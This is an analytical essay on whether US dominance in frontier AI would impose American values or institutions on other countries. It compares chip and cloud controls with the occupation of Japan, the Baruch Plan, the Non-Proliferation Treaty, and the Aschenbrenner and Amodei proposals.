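# Would US control over global AI development impose US values or institutions on other countries?

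## What control over AI development is, and when it imposes values

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, and most of the leading ones are American. American companies also design most of the chips the models run on. Some strategists in the United States want their government to use this position to decide who else develops the technology and on what terms. Such control would limit what other countries can do. It is less obvious whether it would also impose American values or institutions on them, which depends on what the United States controls and what it asks for in return.

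The question matters even to countries that build no frontier AI, because their hospitals, ministries and firms use it. Nearly all countries are in this position. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) describes the position of India, which has a national AI programme worth about $1.14 billion. American firms design most advanced AI chips, factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, and India also relies on others for much of the cloud infrastructure that runs models. A policy change in Washington can therefore affect an Indian clinic that has never dealt with the American government. Many such countries also have little say in the rules. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) notes that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the main international work on governing AI.

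### What a frontier model needs, and who holds it

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on data, which produces a set of learned numbers called the model's weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Skilled people use their expertise to combine them. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, so governments have trouble withholding them. Compute comes from hardware that officials can find, count and stop at a border, which is why Sastry and colleagues think it is the most promising place to intervene.

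Very few companies make the best chips. In the early 2020s, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI processors, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of contract production of the most advanced chips. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The American government influences this supply chain through export controls, which require a licence before goods, software or technology go to foreigners. Officials can refuse the licence or set conditions on who uses the chips and where. But two of these three companies are foreign, so American control over chips depends partly on Taiwanese and Dutch cooperation.

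Frontier training takes tens of thousands of such chips, usually in large data centres whose power and cooling needs make them hard to hide. A few big cloud companies rent out much of the capacity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes how these companies could help a regulator by protecting valuable models from theft, keeping records, checking what customers are doing, and acting against those who break the rules. Controlling cloud access is more precise than controlling chip sales, because a seller has little control over a chip once it has crossed a border, whereas a cloud company can cut off a single customer and later restore the service. Remote controls built into the hardware might one day allow similar control over chips already abroad. Some ideas for governing compute still needed basic research when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

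People are harder to control. A government can grant or deny student and work visas, but civil liberties limit how far a democracy can dictate where researchers work, and expertise is difficult even to measure.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run and alter it. If a company keeps its weights private, a government can order it to deny foreigners access or to sell access only on certain terms. A government can do very little about an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because a copy runs on relatively little hardware and nobody knows where all the copies are. Theft of private weights creates the same problem.

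Sastry and colleagues list three things a government gains from compute: visibility (knowing who is building what), enforcement, and allocation (influence over which AI systems exist, when, and who builds them). Control over global AI development is mostly allocation applied to other countries. Another source of control would be what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could secure whatever outcomes it preferred. That control would not depend on any particular supplier.

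### Four effects on another country

Control can limit a country's AI activity without changing its political institutions. American export controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to obtain the chips for training large models, but the controls have not changed China's courts, constitution or ruling party.

A country may instead have to change its laws or institutions to get access. Lenders have set such conditions for two centuries. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, lists some of the International Monetary Fund's loan conditions, which cover food subsidies, the number of government employees and even taxes on beer. A chip licence can also carry conditions, but requirements to guard the chips impose much less on a country than requirements to change its laws.

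Products can also carry foreign values into a country without any change in its laws or any demand from a foreign official. Singh and Sengupta point out that a model's advice may be acceptable in one culture and inappropriate in another. They ask whether a country is really sovereign over an AI system that it built at home from data reflecting other people's norms.

The most serious effect is replacing a country's system of government. In 1832 Britain, France and Russia made newly independent Greece a monarchy and chose its king, Otto, the underage second son of the King of Bavaria.

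The Chinese case shows that a limit on AI can exist without the other three effects, and the Greek one that a government can fall under foreign direction without any control of technology. Still, limits make some of the other effects more likely. A government that cannot buy chips freely has a reason to accept conditions, and a country that cannot train models will probably import them. Singh and Sengupta offer a formal model of AI sovereignty that captures part of this second link. They score a country's control over its own models as

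M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC}

where x is spending on models, a is how productively the country spends it, D and C are its capacities in data and compute (each between 0 and 1), and θ is how strongly data and compute reinforce each other. If foreign controls push C to zero, the last term vanishes and M falls, though spending on models still counts for something. A separate score, for embedding local languages and values, depends only on what the country spends for that purpose, so a chip embargo would leave it untouched. That seems too generous. A government without compute has to embed its values by adapting somebody else's model, and can do so only as far as the supplier allows or an open-weight model is available.

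### What counts as imposition

Imposition means making a country adopt values or institutions that it could not refuse without intolerable consequences. Values and institutions often spread in other ways. Persuasion changes what a government wants. A parliament may freely copy a foreign privacy law because it admires it, even if nobody abroad asked it to. Trade gives each side something it prefers to what it had, and either can refuse the deal.

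Krasner defines imposition more strictly, placing it on one scale with coercion according to how much the target would lose by refusing. A coerced state can still refuse and suffer the sanctions, while a state subject to imposition is so weak that it must accept the demand or cease to exist. The "tolerable cost" standard also counts severe coercion as imposition. This standard suits AI better, since a country without frontier models is more likely to lose growth or military strength than to cease to exist.

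What a state would lose by refusing an agreement matters, and the agreement's wording does not show it. In 1878 the European powers made protection of religious minorities a condition of recognising new Balkan states, and after the First World War the victors demanded similar protections from Poland and several other states. Krasner classes the earlier demands as coercion, because the Balkan leaders had some leverage and could hope to evade the terms. Most of the later demands count as imposition, because the new rulers would have had no states to rule if they had not signed.

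A strong state can also make refusal worse for the other side before any talks begin. Suppose a country buys chips on the open market, and the United States then introduces a licence requirement and offers licences to governments that pass certain laws. Accepting leaves the country better off than having no chips, but worse off than it was before the requirement. Krasner, using political scientist Lloyd Gruber's term, calls this "go it alone" power, because the stronger side has removed the status quo as an option. A defender of the policy would answer that nobody owed the country chips, so the licence is an ordinary bargain. This argument has some force if the country never had access to chips. If it did, its earlier position seems the fairer baseline, since otherwise any threat would count as an offer once it was carried out.

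International law gives the defender some support. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that every state may freely choose its political, economic, social and cultural system, and that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion against those choices. American support for the contras, the armed groups fighting Nicaragua's government, broke that rule. But the court did not find that the United States broke it by ending economic aid, cutting Nicaragua's sugar import quota by 90% and imposing a trade embargo. By that reasoning, refusing to sell chips would probably not be unlawful intervention. A country could still face ruin if it held out, so the legal answer does not settle whether a condition amounts to imposition.

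Rivalry between great powers makes it easier for other countries to refuse. Krasner considers imposition very unlikely when the major powers pursue opposing policies, because even a weak target can then find outside help. A second AI supplier with good enough products gives a country similar protection.

A foreign ban on training large models expresses a judgement about risk that the country under the ban may not share, and it overrides that country's own judgement. This is an objection to drawing the line at values and institutions. But the ban does not make the country adopt the foreign judgement, teach it or write it into law, and that difference is large enough to distinguish overriding a country's judgement from imposing values on it.

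### American values and shared ones

A condition set by the US government does not have to reflect specifically American values. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, includes freedom from torture and slavery, freedom of expression and a right to education. Governments of very different kinds have endorsed it. A licence that forbade a buyer to use chips to persecute a minority would apply values those governments have endorsed. A licence that required a country to legalise most hateful speech would export a more distinctly American value, because American law permits most such speech and the law in many democracies does not.

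A country's endorsement of shared values is weak evidence that it believes in them, and the United States is awkwardly placed to uphold those values. By Krasner's count, Norway had ratified 18 of the 22 United Nations human rights instruments as of September 1987, the Soviet Union 14 and the United States six.

A demand can be an imposition even if it reflects widely shared values. The treaty that Poland signed after the First World War guaranteed equal protection to all inhabitants and primary schooling in minority languages, and it ruled out elections on Saturdays out of respect for the Jewish Sabbath. Most readers today would approve of these terms, but Poland had no real choice about accepting them. The content of a demand bears on whether it was justifiable, not on whether the country could refuse it.

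Americans also disagree about their values, and their government's official position changes. President Reagan praised the contras as "freedom fighters", while Congress restricted their funding to humanitarian aid from October 1984. The United States did not formally accept the principle of non-intervention until the 1930s. A foreign government that changes its laws to suit one US administration may face different demands from the next.

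### When control would be legitimate

Legitimacy is the right to set rules for others, which a state can lack even when it has the power to set them. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, also distinguish legitimacy from the widespread belief that an institution has the right to rule, since that belief may be mistaken. If an institution is legitimate, those under its rules have a moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule.

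The simplest view is that an international institution is legitimate if and only if states created it by agreement, through the recognised procedures of international law. This rule is appealing because it is easy to check and protects small states against large ones. An American regime would meet it if other governments had signed up, but not if Washington ran the regime alone.

Buchanan and Keohane reject this view. They argue that many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on by consenting. Consent from a weak democracy means more, but it is often hardly voluntary, since staying out of a body such as the World Trade Organization would seriously harm the country. They also reject the claim that a universal veto is needed to protect weak states, because tyrannies would get the same veto and weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states acting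 outside institutions than inside them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* adds that states that join the United Nations cannot leave it unilaterally, so consent once given can bind a country to rules that develop long afterwards.

Their own standard has three parts:

- Democratic states that respect rights must give their continuing consent. A few may hold out, but without this consent there is a strong presumption of illegitimacy.
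- The institution must not persist in serious injustice, must deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would deliver much better, and must roughly do what it professes to do. They criticise the International Monetary Fund on the last point, for going easy in the 1990s on borrowers with powerful patrons.
- It must give outsiders the information they need to judge it, and must be open to revising its goals and the terms on which it answers to others.

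The standard allows for degrees and exceptions. An institution might fall short on one or two of the conditions in the second part and still be legitimate if no workable alternative existed, the situation without it was bad enough, and it was willing and able to correct its faults. Advocates of US control over AI could appeal to this exception by arguing that an uncontrolled race risks catastrophe. They would then have to show that no shared arrangement could control the race and that the US government would accept correction from outside.

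Buchanan and Keohane had multilateral bodies in mind for their standard, not a licensing office in one country's government. But Keohane later adapted it to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, so it can apply beyond its original setting. If anything, the standard is harder to meet when one state decides what others may build, because those states have no formal part in making the rules.

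### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every arrangement for control, from the occupation of Japan in 1945 to recent deals for American AI chips:

1. What is controlled? It may be chips, data centres, people, weights, or a whole government.
2. What must the other country change? It may have to stop an activity, guard what it buys, rewrite a law, or replace its constitution.
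3. Can it refuse at tolerable cost? This depends on other suppliers, on how much the country stands to lose, and on whether the stronger side has already taken away the option of carrying on as before.
4. Who can amend or end the arrangement? A country that accepted terms freely may find years later that only Washington can change them.

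## Two American precedents: occupied Japan and the plan to control atomic energy

In the first year after the Second World War, the United States attempted two different kinds of control over other countries. It occupied Japan and rewrote its institutions. It also proposed an international authority over atomic energy, which would have restricted a single technology and left every government in place. Japan has kept the constitution that American officers drafted. The atomic plan never took effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which later served some of the same purposes, divided its members unequally into states that could keep nuclear weapons and states that had to forgo them.

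### How Japan got its constitution

The Potsdam Declaration of July 1945, which set out the Allied terms of surrender, promised Japan a government resting on "the freely expressed will of the Japanese people". General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation, at first left it to Japanese officials to propose a new constitution. According to Schlager Group's *Constitution of Japan*, he considered their two drafts mere rewrites of the 1889 constitution. One version reached the press on 1 February 1946. The surviving translation, *Constitutional Investigation Committee Provisional Draft Published in the Mainichi Shimbun* (1946), opens by calling Japan a monarchy and leaves the rights of sovereignty with the emperor.

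MacArthur then gave the work to his own staff. Committees at his headquarters started on 4 February and had a complete draft of 92 articles eight days later, according to records at Japan's National Diet Library. A staff list on the American text, the National Diet Library's *Constitution of Japan* (1946), has the surname "Sirota" beside the bill of rights. This was Beate Sirota, a 22-year-old who had grown up in Tokyo and who drafted the clauses on women's equality.

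The Americans handed over their draft on 13 February. General Courtney Whitney, who ran the drafting, told the Japanese ministers that accepting it would help protect the emperor from Allied governments that wanted to try him as a war criminal. If the cabinet refused, MacArthur was ready to present the draft to the Japanese public himself. According to the National Diet Library, the cabinet decided on 22 February to accept it in effect. The cabinet had no army and no foreign government to turn to. This comes close to imposition even by Krasner's strict definition.

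The new constitution moved sovereignty from the emperor to the people and left the emperor as a symbol. It guaranteed women's right to vote, workers' right to bargain collectively and equal access to education, and it renounced war and armed forces. The parliament followed the British model rather than the American one because the occupation authorities thought it better suited Japan's experience of parliamentary government in the 1920s. *Socialization and hegemonic power* (Ikenberry and Kupchan, 1990) also describes reforms outside the constitution. Tenants had worked nearly half of Japan's farmland before the war, and land reform cut that share to a tenth. The Americans rebuilt the school curriculum on their own model. They also removed the holding companies of the zaibatsu, the conglomerates that dominated industry, but gave up on dissolving the conglomerates entirely because they wanted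 the economy to recover.

Japanese officials did alter the draft. The National Diet Library's *Drafting the Constitution of Japan (March 2 Draft)* describes how a cabinet minister, Joji Matsumoto, prepared a Japanese version against a deadline of 11 March. The Americans had proposed a parliament with one house, and the Japanese got a second. They also removed a guarantee of equal protection for foreigners and a clause giving the state ultimate ownership of land. Parliament then added a right to minimum standards of "wholesome and cultured living" and inserted a phrase into the article renouncing war. Supporters of rearmament later used that phrase to argue that Japan could keep forces for self-defence. The lower house approved the result by 421 votes to 8. But the Americans had to approve every change, and nobody in Japan could have restored the emperor's sovereignty.

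The constitution took effect in May 1947, and Wikipedia's *Constitution of Japan* lists no amendments to it. One reason it has lasted is that an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses and a majority in a referendum. Governments have also found ways around the text, most obviously by creating the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. Ikenberry and Kupchan put more weight on the war, which had discredited the old rulers among people who felt betrayed by them. Most of the bureaucracy stayed in place, so the state kept working. Denison's 2020 paper for the Cato Institute, drawing on work by the political scientist David Edelstein, adds that the Soviet threat gave the Japanese a reason to tolerate the Americans and the Americans a reason to stay.

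Japan has been free to amend its constitution since it regained independence in 1952. The fact that it has kept the document for so long is decent evidence that most Japanese came to accept it, and their acceptance makes the constitution more legitimate now. But the cabinet's decision in February 1946 was still not a free choice.

### Whether Japan is typical

Outside attempts to build democracies have generally gone much worse than the one in Japan, though American leaders have often cited Japan as proof that outsiders can succeed. President George W. Bush cited Japan and West Germany as precedents for Afghanistan and Iraq.

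Impositions of this kind are common in history. Owen (2002), in *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions*, identified 198 cases between 1555 and 2000 in which a state used force to promote particular institutions in another. States with several types of regime did this, usually to promote their own institutions, and their targets tended to be unstable and strategically important. The cases cluster in three periods, and promotion was most intense when ideological conflict crossed borders and the great powers were highly insecure. Owen argues that a great power in need of influence installs the institutions most likely to keep its ideological friends in power. If he is right, rivalry with China could be enough to lead an American government to impose institutions, even if it had no ideological commitment to spreading them. Owen counted only promotion by force, so a condition on a chip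 licence would not have qualified.

In *Forced to Be Free?*, Downes and Monten (2013) tested whether forcibly removing another country's leader produces democracy. They examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which the target remained formally sovereign, drawn from a dataset of 107 cases going back to 1816. They matched each target with similar countries that had no such intervention, because interveners may pick countries where democracy was unlikely anyway. On average, the targets gained little democracy by comparison and were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. In the Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, they also report that the United States was no better at producing democracy than other democracies were, and that democracies were no better at it than autocracies.

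Imposed democracy survived mainly where the country was already rich, had few ethnic or linguistic divisions and had some experience of representative government. Poor, divided countries are the easiest to invade but the least likely to democratise afterwards. The intervening country also had to build institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, because replacing the leader alone did little. Japan and West Germany met these conditions. France, Belgium and the Netherlands became democracies again in 1945, but there the Allies were restoring governments that Germany had overthrown.

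Some of this depends on how one counts. Peceny (2014) points out in *Article Review 26* that efforts to build institutions have a strong positive association with democracy across all 6,618 observations in the dataset. In the matched comparison, the association is significant only at the 10% level, meaning chance alone would produce one that strong up to a tenth of the time. Peceny accepts that the matched result deserves more weight. But the definition leaves out countries whose leader the intervener did not remove, such as El Salvador in the 1980s, where American pressure seems to have helped democracy. It also leaves out failures, such as American support for the losing side in Angola. Peceny suspects that the two omissions would roughly cancel out, though nobody has checked.

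The raw numbers for American regime change are poor. According to Denison, Downes and Monten found that three of 28 American regime changes produced a lasting democracy. Downes (2011), in *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, found that more than 40% of all targets had a civil war within ten years. About 65% of foreign-installed leaders later lost power by force, compared with less than 20% of leaders in general. Easterly and colleagues, using declassified CIA and KGB documents, estimated that American and Soviet interventions during the Cold War each reduced later democracy by about 33%.

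James Dobbins of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, has argued that the time, manpower and money the intervener spends matter most. Japan cannot settle this dispute, because it had both favourable conditions and a huge American effort. Iraq is more informative because a huge effort was clearly not enough there, though it may still be necessary. The United States spent a decade and trillions of dollars in Iraq, and by 2012 Downes and Monten judged the country barely more democratic than before the invasion.

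All these studies measure whether democracy took hold, not whether the United States imposed something. The CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954, and a dictatorship followed. The intervention was an imposition even though it did not bring democracy. Downes adds that, apart from Grenada in 1983, no democracy that changed another country's regime during the Cold War tried to make that country democratic. These democracies wanted reliable anti-communists. A government with great power over others may impose whatever suits it at the time, even if that does not reflect its own values.

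### How a dominant state's norms take hold

Most countries that have adopted American norms since 1945 never had an American military governor. Ikenberry and Kupchan describe three mechanisms by which a dominant state's norms take hold among foreign leaders:

- In normative persuasion, foreign leaders change their beliefs first, through diplomacy, study abroad or cultural exchange, and their policies follow.
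- In external inducement, the dominant state uses threats or rewards to change a country's policies. Its leaders come to believe in those policies later.
- In internal reconstruction, the dominant state takes over a country and rebuilds its institutions. Local leaders grow used to them and gradually accept them as their own. Japan is the main example.

Leaders have selfish reasons to start believing in policies they first adopted under pressure. A government looks weak when it gives way to a foreign power, and less weak if it can claim to act on principle. Rivals can use the new principles to attack leaders who still talk in the old way. People are also uncomfortable acting against their beliefs for long, and officials who sit in the same international bodies for years tend to absorb those bodies' assumptions.

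Ikenberry and Kupchan claim that leaders accept foreign norms mainly after wars and political crises, when the dominant state is trying to build a new order and the leaders' own position at home is in doubt. They also claim that persuasion rarely works without material pressure or reward, and that norms must reach the ruling elite to have much effect. This fits President Wilson's reception in Europe in December 1918, when crowds in France and Britain cheered him and his plans for a liberal peace. The conservative governments there had just won a war and felt secure, and by Ikenberry and Kupchan's account Wilson offered no economic or military assistance to back up his programme. The two governments accepted the League of Nations but rejected much of the rest. After 1945 the same countries were nearly bankrupt. Marshall Plan money helped centrist coalitions win the argument for open trade,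 and the United States in turn accepted a larger role for the welfare state than it had wanted.

*Hegemony and socialisation of the mass public* (Wang, 2003) objects that this account neglects ordinary citizens. In a democracy, leaders who privately doubt foreign norms may still follow them because their voters have come to believe in them. Wang tests this argument on postwar Japan's cooperation with American policy on China. The point matters for AI because a chatbot, unlike a trade negotiator, reaches citizens directly.

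Ikenberry and Kupchan admit they can't easily show that a leader's beliefs have changed, because a leader who complies out of fear behaves much like one who complies out of conviction. They describe their cases as "plausibility probes", chosen to see whether the theory deserved further testing. Norms can also work against the state that spread them. Liberal ideas eased British rule in India and later helped the movement that ended it. The pacifism that American officers had written into Japanese law hindered US efforts to make Japan rearm in the 1950s.

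A country that tightened its laws to obtain American chips would be responding to external inducement. On Ikenberry and Kupchan's account, its leaders would probably comply without much conviction unless they were also in political trouble at home.

Unlike the occupation of Japan, a lead in AI would not put American officials in another country's ministries. The Japanese reforms needed an army of occupation, a bureaucracy that carried out its orders and almost seven years. Japan had also started a war and lost it, which gave the Allies a justification that nobody has against a country that simply wants computing power. But AI could also make imposition easier. Shortages of troops, money and public patience have limited past attempts to remake other countries. A decisive strategic advantage in AI might let the United States threaten a country with ruin without occupying it, which would remove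 most of those limits.

### The Baruch Plan

In mid-1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs, and no other country had any. American officials expected the monopoly to end and wanted a system of control in place before it did.

A State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with expert advisers led by David Lilienthal, worked out the basic idea that March. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking. Reactors and bombs use the same ore and many of the same plants, so inspectors who only watched national facilities would have to guess at each government's intentions. If an international body owned every mine and every dangerous plant, any national plant of that kind would be a violation, whatever the government intended.

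Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a tougher version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. It would have worked as follows:

1. A new International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium and thorium, and would license safer uses such as medical research.
2. Its inspectors would have free access to every country to survey ore and look for secret plants.
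3. States would face swift punishment for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the authority's plants. The permanent members of the Security Council would have no veto to protect a violator.
4. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority everything it knew about production.

Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later and reversed the order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy existing bombs within three months after it took effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In 1947 the Soviet Union added periodic international inspection but still refused international ownership. The Americans answered that they would be giving up their bombs without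 any reliable way to detect a hidden Soviet programme. They had reason to worry, because Stalin had ordered a full-scale effort to build the bomb in August 1945.

The commission approved the main American principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement, which never came. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

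The plan did not require the Soviet Union to hold free elections or give up communism, but Soviet leaders still saw it as American domination. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists and inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, and the Americans would, in practice, have decided when the system was working well enough to give the bombs up. Even then, American scientists would have kept their experience of building them. Countries friendly to the United States held most of the votes at the United Nations, as the ten-to-none result showed. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could not have stopped that majority from authorising punishment, and possibly war, against it.

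The plan would also have required more change in Soviet institutions than its technical language suggested. The Soviet state owned and centrally planned all industry, and it depended on secrecy. Under the plan, a foreign-run authority would have owned mines and plants inside the country and decided how much atomic power the Soviet economy could have. A rule about one technology can therefore require a country to change its institutions if the technology is important enough.

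In the plan's defence, it would have bound the United States too. Americans would have lost control of their mines and plants, and their government would have surrendered a monopoly that few states would willingly give up. The final arrangement would have been fairly equal, and most of the inequality lay in the order of the steps. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step, and neither could give the other reason to expect that it would keep its promises. The Soviet proposal was just as lopsided in the Soviets' favour.

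The Baruch Plan did not impose anything on the Soviet Union, because the Soviet Union could refuse it and was willing to accept the consequences. A smaller country without its own scientists and uranium would have had much less choice.

The plan is an attractive model for AI because advanced chips and large data centres, like uranium and enrichment plants, are scarce and fairly easy to find. But a model's weights, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied. The US government owned the American bomb programme outright, whereas private companies build frontier AI. Governments in 1946 had also seen Hiroshima and agreed on what they feared, but there is no such agreement about AI. An authority that owned all advanced AI would reach into medicine, finance, education and the press, so the Soviet objection about economic control would be stronger. The satellite consortium Intelsat later made a version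 of international ownership work, but no member had to give up a weapon to join.

American control of AI is also harder to defend than the Baruch Plan was, because Baruch offered to hand atomic technology over to an international body eventually. The Soviet Union found American control intolerable even as a transitional stage, and a regime that kept AI in American hands would make such control permanent.

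### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

After losing its nuclear monopoly, the United States tried to control how other countries used nuclear technology by supplying it to them. President Eisenhower announced this policy, known as Atoms for Peace, at the United Nations in December 1953. The United States then offered research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries that promised to use them peacefully and accepted outside checks on their use. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, gradually took over much of the checking.

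The conditions concerned the equipment and had very little to do with how the buyer governed itself. Franco's Spain, the Shah's Iran and apartheid South Africa all signed agreements, as did democracies. This is good evidence that a government can control a technology abroad without exporting its political values. India's 1974 nuclear test shows the risk of relying on a promise when supplying a technology. India made the plutonium for the test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States.

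The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, extended the bargain to all its members. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection of its nuclear material. In return, it has a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

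The two promises are very unequal. Inspectors can check whether Brazil is diverting uranium, but the five have no deadline for disarming and no inspectors to enforce one. World stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, yet all five still have weapons more than half a century after the treaty took effect. Indian officials have called the system "nuclear apartheid". India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

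Nearly all other states did join the treaty, and many had sound reasons of their own. A country that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours do the same, and an American ally could rely on American weapons. The treaty was therefore more than domination by the strong, but consent was not always free. In the mid-1970s the United States pressed South Korea to drop its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, and put both reactor financing and the alliance in question. South Korea gave way because it depended on American troops to deter an invasion from the North, and refusing would have put its security at great risk. Even so, the United States was demanding restraint with a technology, and South Korea's military dictatorship continued as before.

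Changing the terms is difficult for the weaker class because any amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Supply agreements have sometimes been less secure than the treaty. In 1963 the United States agreed to provide fuel for India's Tarapur power station for thirty years, but a 1978 US law required buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, including those unrelated to American supplies. India refused and American deliveries stopped, but India was able to hold out because France took over the supply in 1982. In 2008 the supplier countries, at American urging, exempted India from the same requirement, although it still had not joined the treaty and by then had a nuclear arsenal.

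Some people propose a similar bargain for AI, in which countries would renounce the most dangerous systems and receive useful ones in return. The nuclear treaty had several advantages that this bargain would lack. It divides countries into two classes by a clear test, whether they had set off a nuclear explosion by a set date, whereas the AI frontier moves every few months. Inspectors can weigh uranium and check the result against records, but they have no comparable way to account for copies of a model. The treaty also had Soviet backing from the start. If China opposed an American regime for AI, the United States would be the only country in the privileged class, and China would have strong reason to help others evade the rules.

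A country would also lose more by giving up frontier AI than by giving up the bomb. Japan and Germany became rich without nuclear weapons, and they could still build nuclear power stations. The same AI model can help plan an attack, design a drug or run a tax office, so it is much harder to renounce the dangerous uses and keep the rest. Dependence on foreign AI would bring in foreign values in a way that foreign nuclear supply never did. An American-built reactor could supply electricity to Franco's Spain without influencing what people there read about their own government.

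## Proposals for a decisive American lead

Since 2024, several people close to the American AI industry have argued that the United States, alone or with other democracies, should get far enough ahead in AI to set terms for everyone else. The best-known proposals come from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Both take Atoms for Peace as a model and would give a share of the benefits to countries that accept limits. Unlike Baruch, neither promises that an international authority would eventually own the technology.

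The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", a government crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people at most mental work). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) adds the security argument that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab and so could steal whatever the companies build.

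### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, begins with military power. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would amount to billions of automated scientists who could do decades of weapons research in a few years. He compares the resulting advantage to the one in the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks.

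Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side. Better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot-run factories could build enough interceptors to stop the remaining missiles. This is the most concrete account of a decisive strategic advantage among these proposals, but it is all conjecture about weapons that nobody has built.

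Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, and says this is mainly a prediction. In *IV. The Project*, he describes the leading labs "voluntarily" merging into a national effort, perhaps through defence contracts, while Congress pays trillions of dollars for chips and power and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The forecast still has time to come true, but Dubach (2026) points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 2026 the labs had not merged and no coalition of democracies had formed.

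Other countries would get different offers depending on their relations with Washington:

- Close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would pool their scientists and supply chains with the United States, as Britain did for the atomic bomb under the secret Quebec Agreement.
- A wider group, including non-democracies, would share the peaceful benefits and receive a promise that nobody would use superintelligence to attack them. In exchange, they would give up building their own and accept limits on uses with military value.
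- China and other adversaries would get an offer once they had clearly lost the race. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs, and they would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

None of these terms requires a country to hold elections or rewrite its constitution. Aschenbrenner defends democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants societies that can notice and correct their mistakes. As written, the plan, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, limits what other countries build and leaves their governments alone.

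Aschenbrenner expects China to accept the offer because it would have no other option, and he says that American military power would ultimately back the rules. This is a very large-scale example of what Lloyd Gruber calls "go it alone" power, since no country could turn the offer down and carry on as before. China's protection from interference would also depend entirely on an American promise.

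### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. Its opponents would eventually be isolated and better off taking the same bargain. Amodei hoped this might produce an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

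This goes further than Aschenbrenner's offer, because countries would have to back a political programme as well as limit their AI. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, reads Amodei's essay as a plan for peaceful regime change, in which AI would get information past the censors and better-informed Chinese citizens would then bring about democratic reforms themselves. Whether that counts as imposition depends on whether the government's consent matters or the citizens'. The Chinese government would certainly refuse if it could, but its citizens might be glad of the information, and the plan relies on persuading them rather than forcing them.

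Amodei's 2026 essays keep the main parts of the plan. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still wants to deny China chips and arm democracies, and he argues that a coalition with the best AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He also wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Doing so would interfere in those countries' politics, and it would be hard to reconcile with the kind of guarantee that Aschenbrenner would offer China.

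In January he worried more than before about democracies. He ranked them second only to the Chinese Communist Party among those who might abuse powerful AI, ahead of other autocracies and AI companies like his own. Because AI tools need few people to run them, a government could use them to get around the officials and soldiers who would normally refuse an unlawful order. He says democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He also raises, without quite adopting it, the view that autocracy will be as unworkable after powerful AI as feudalism was after the industrial revolution.

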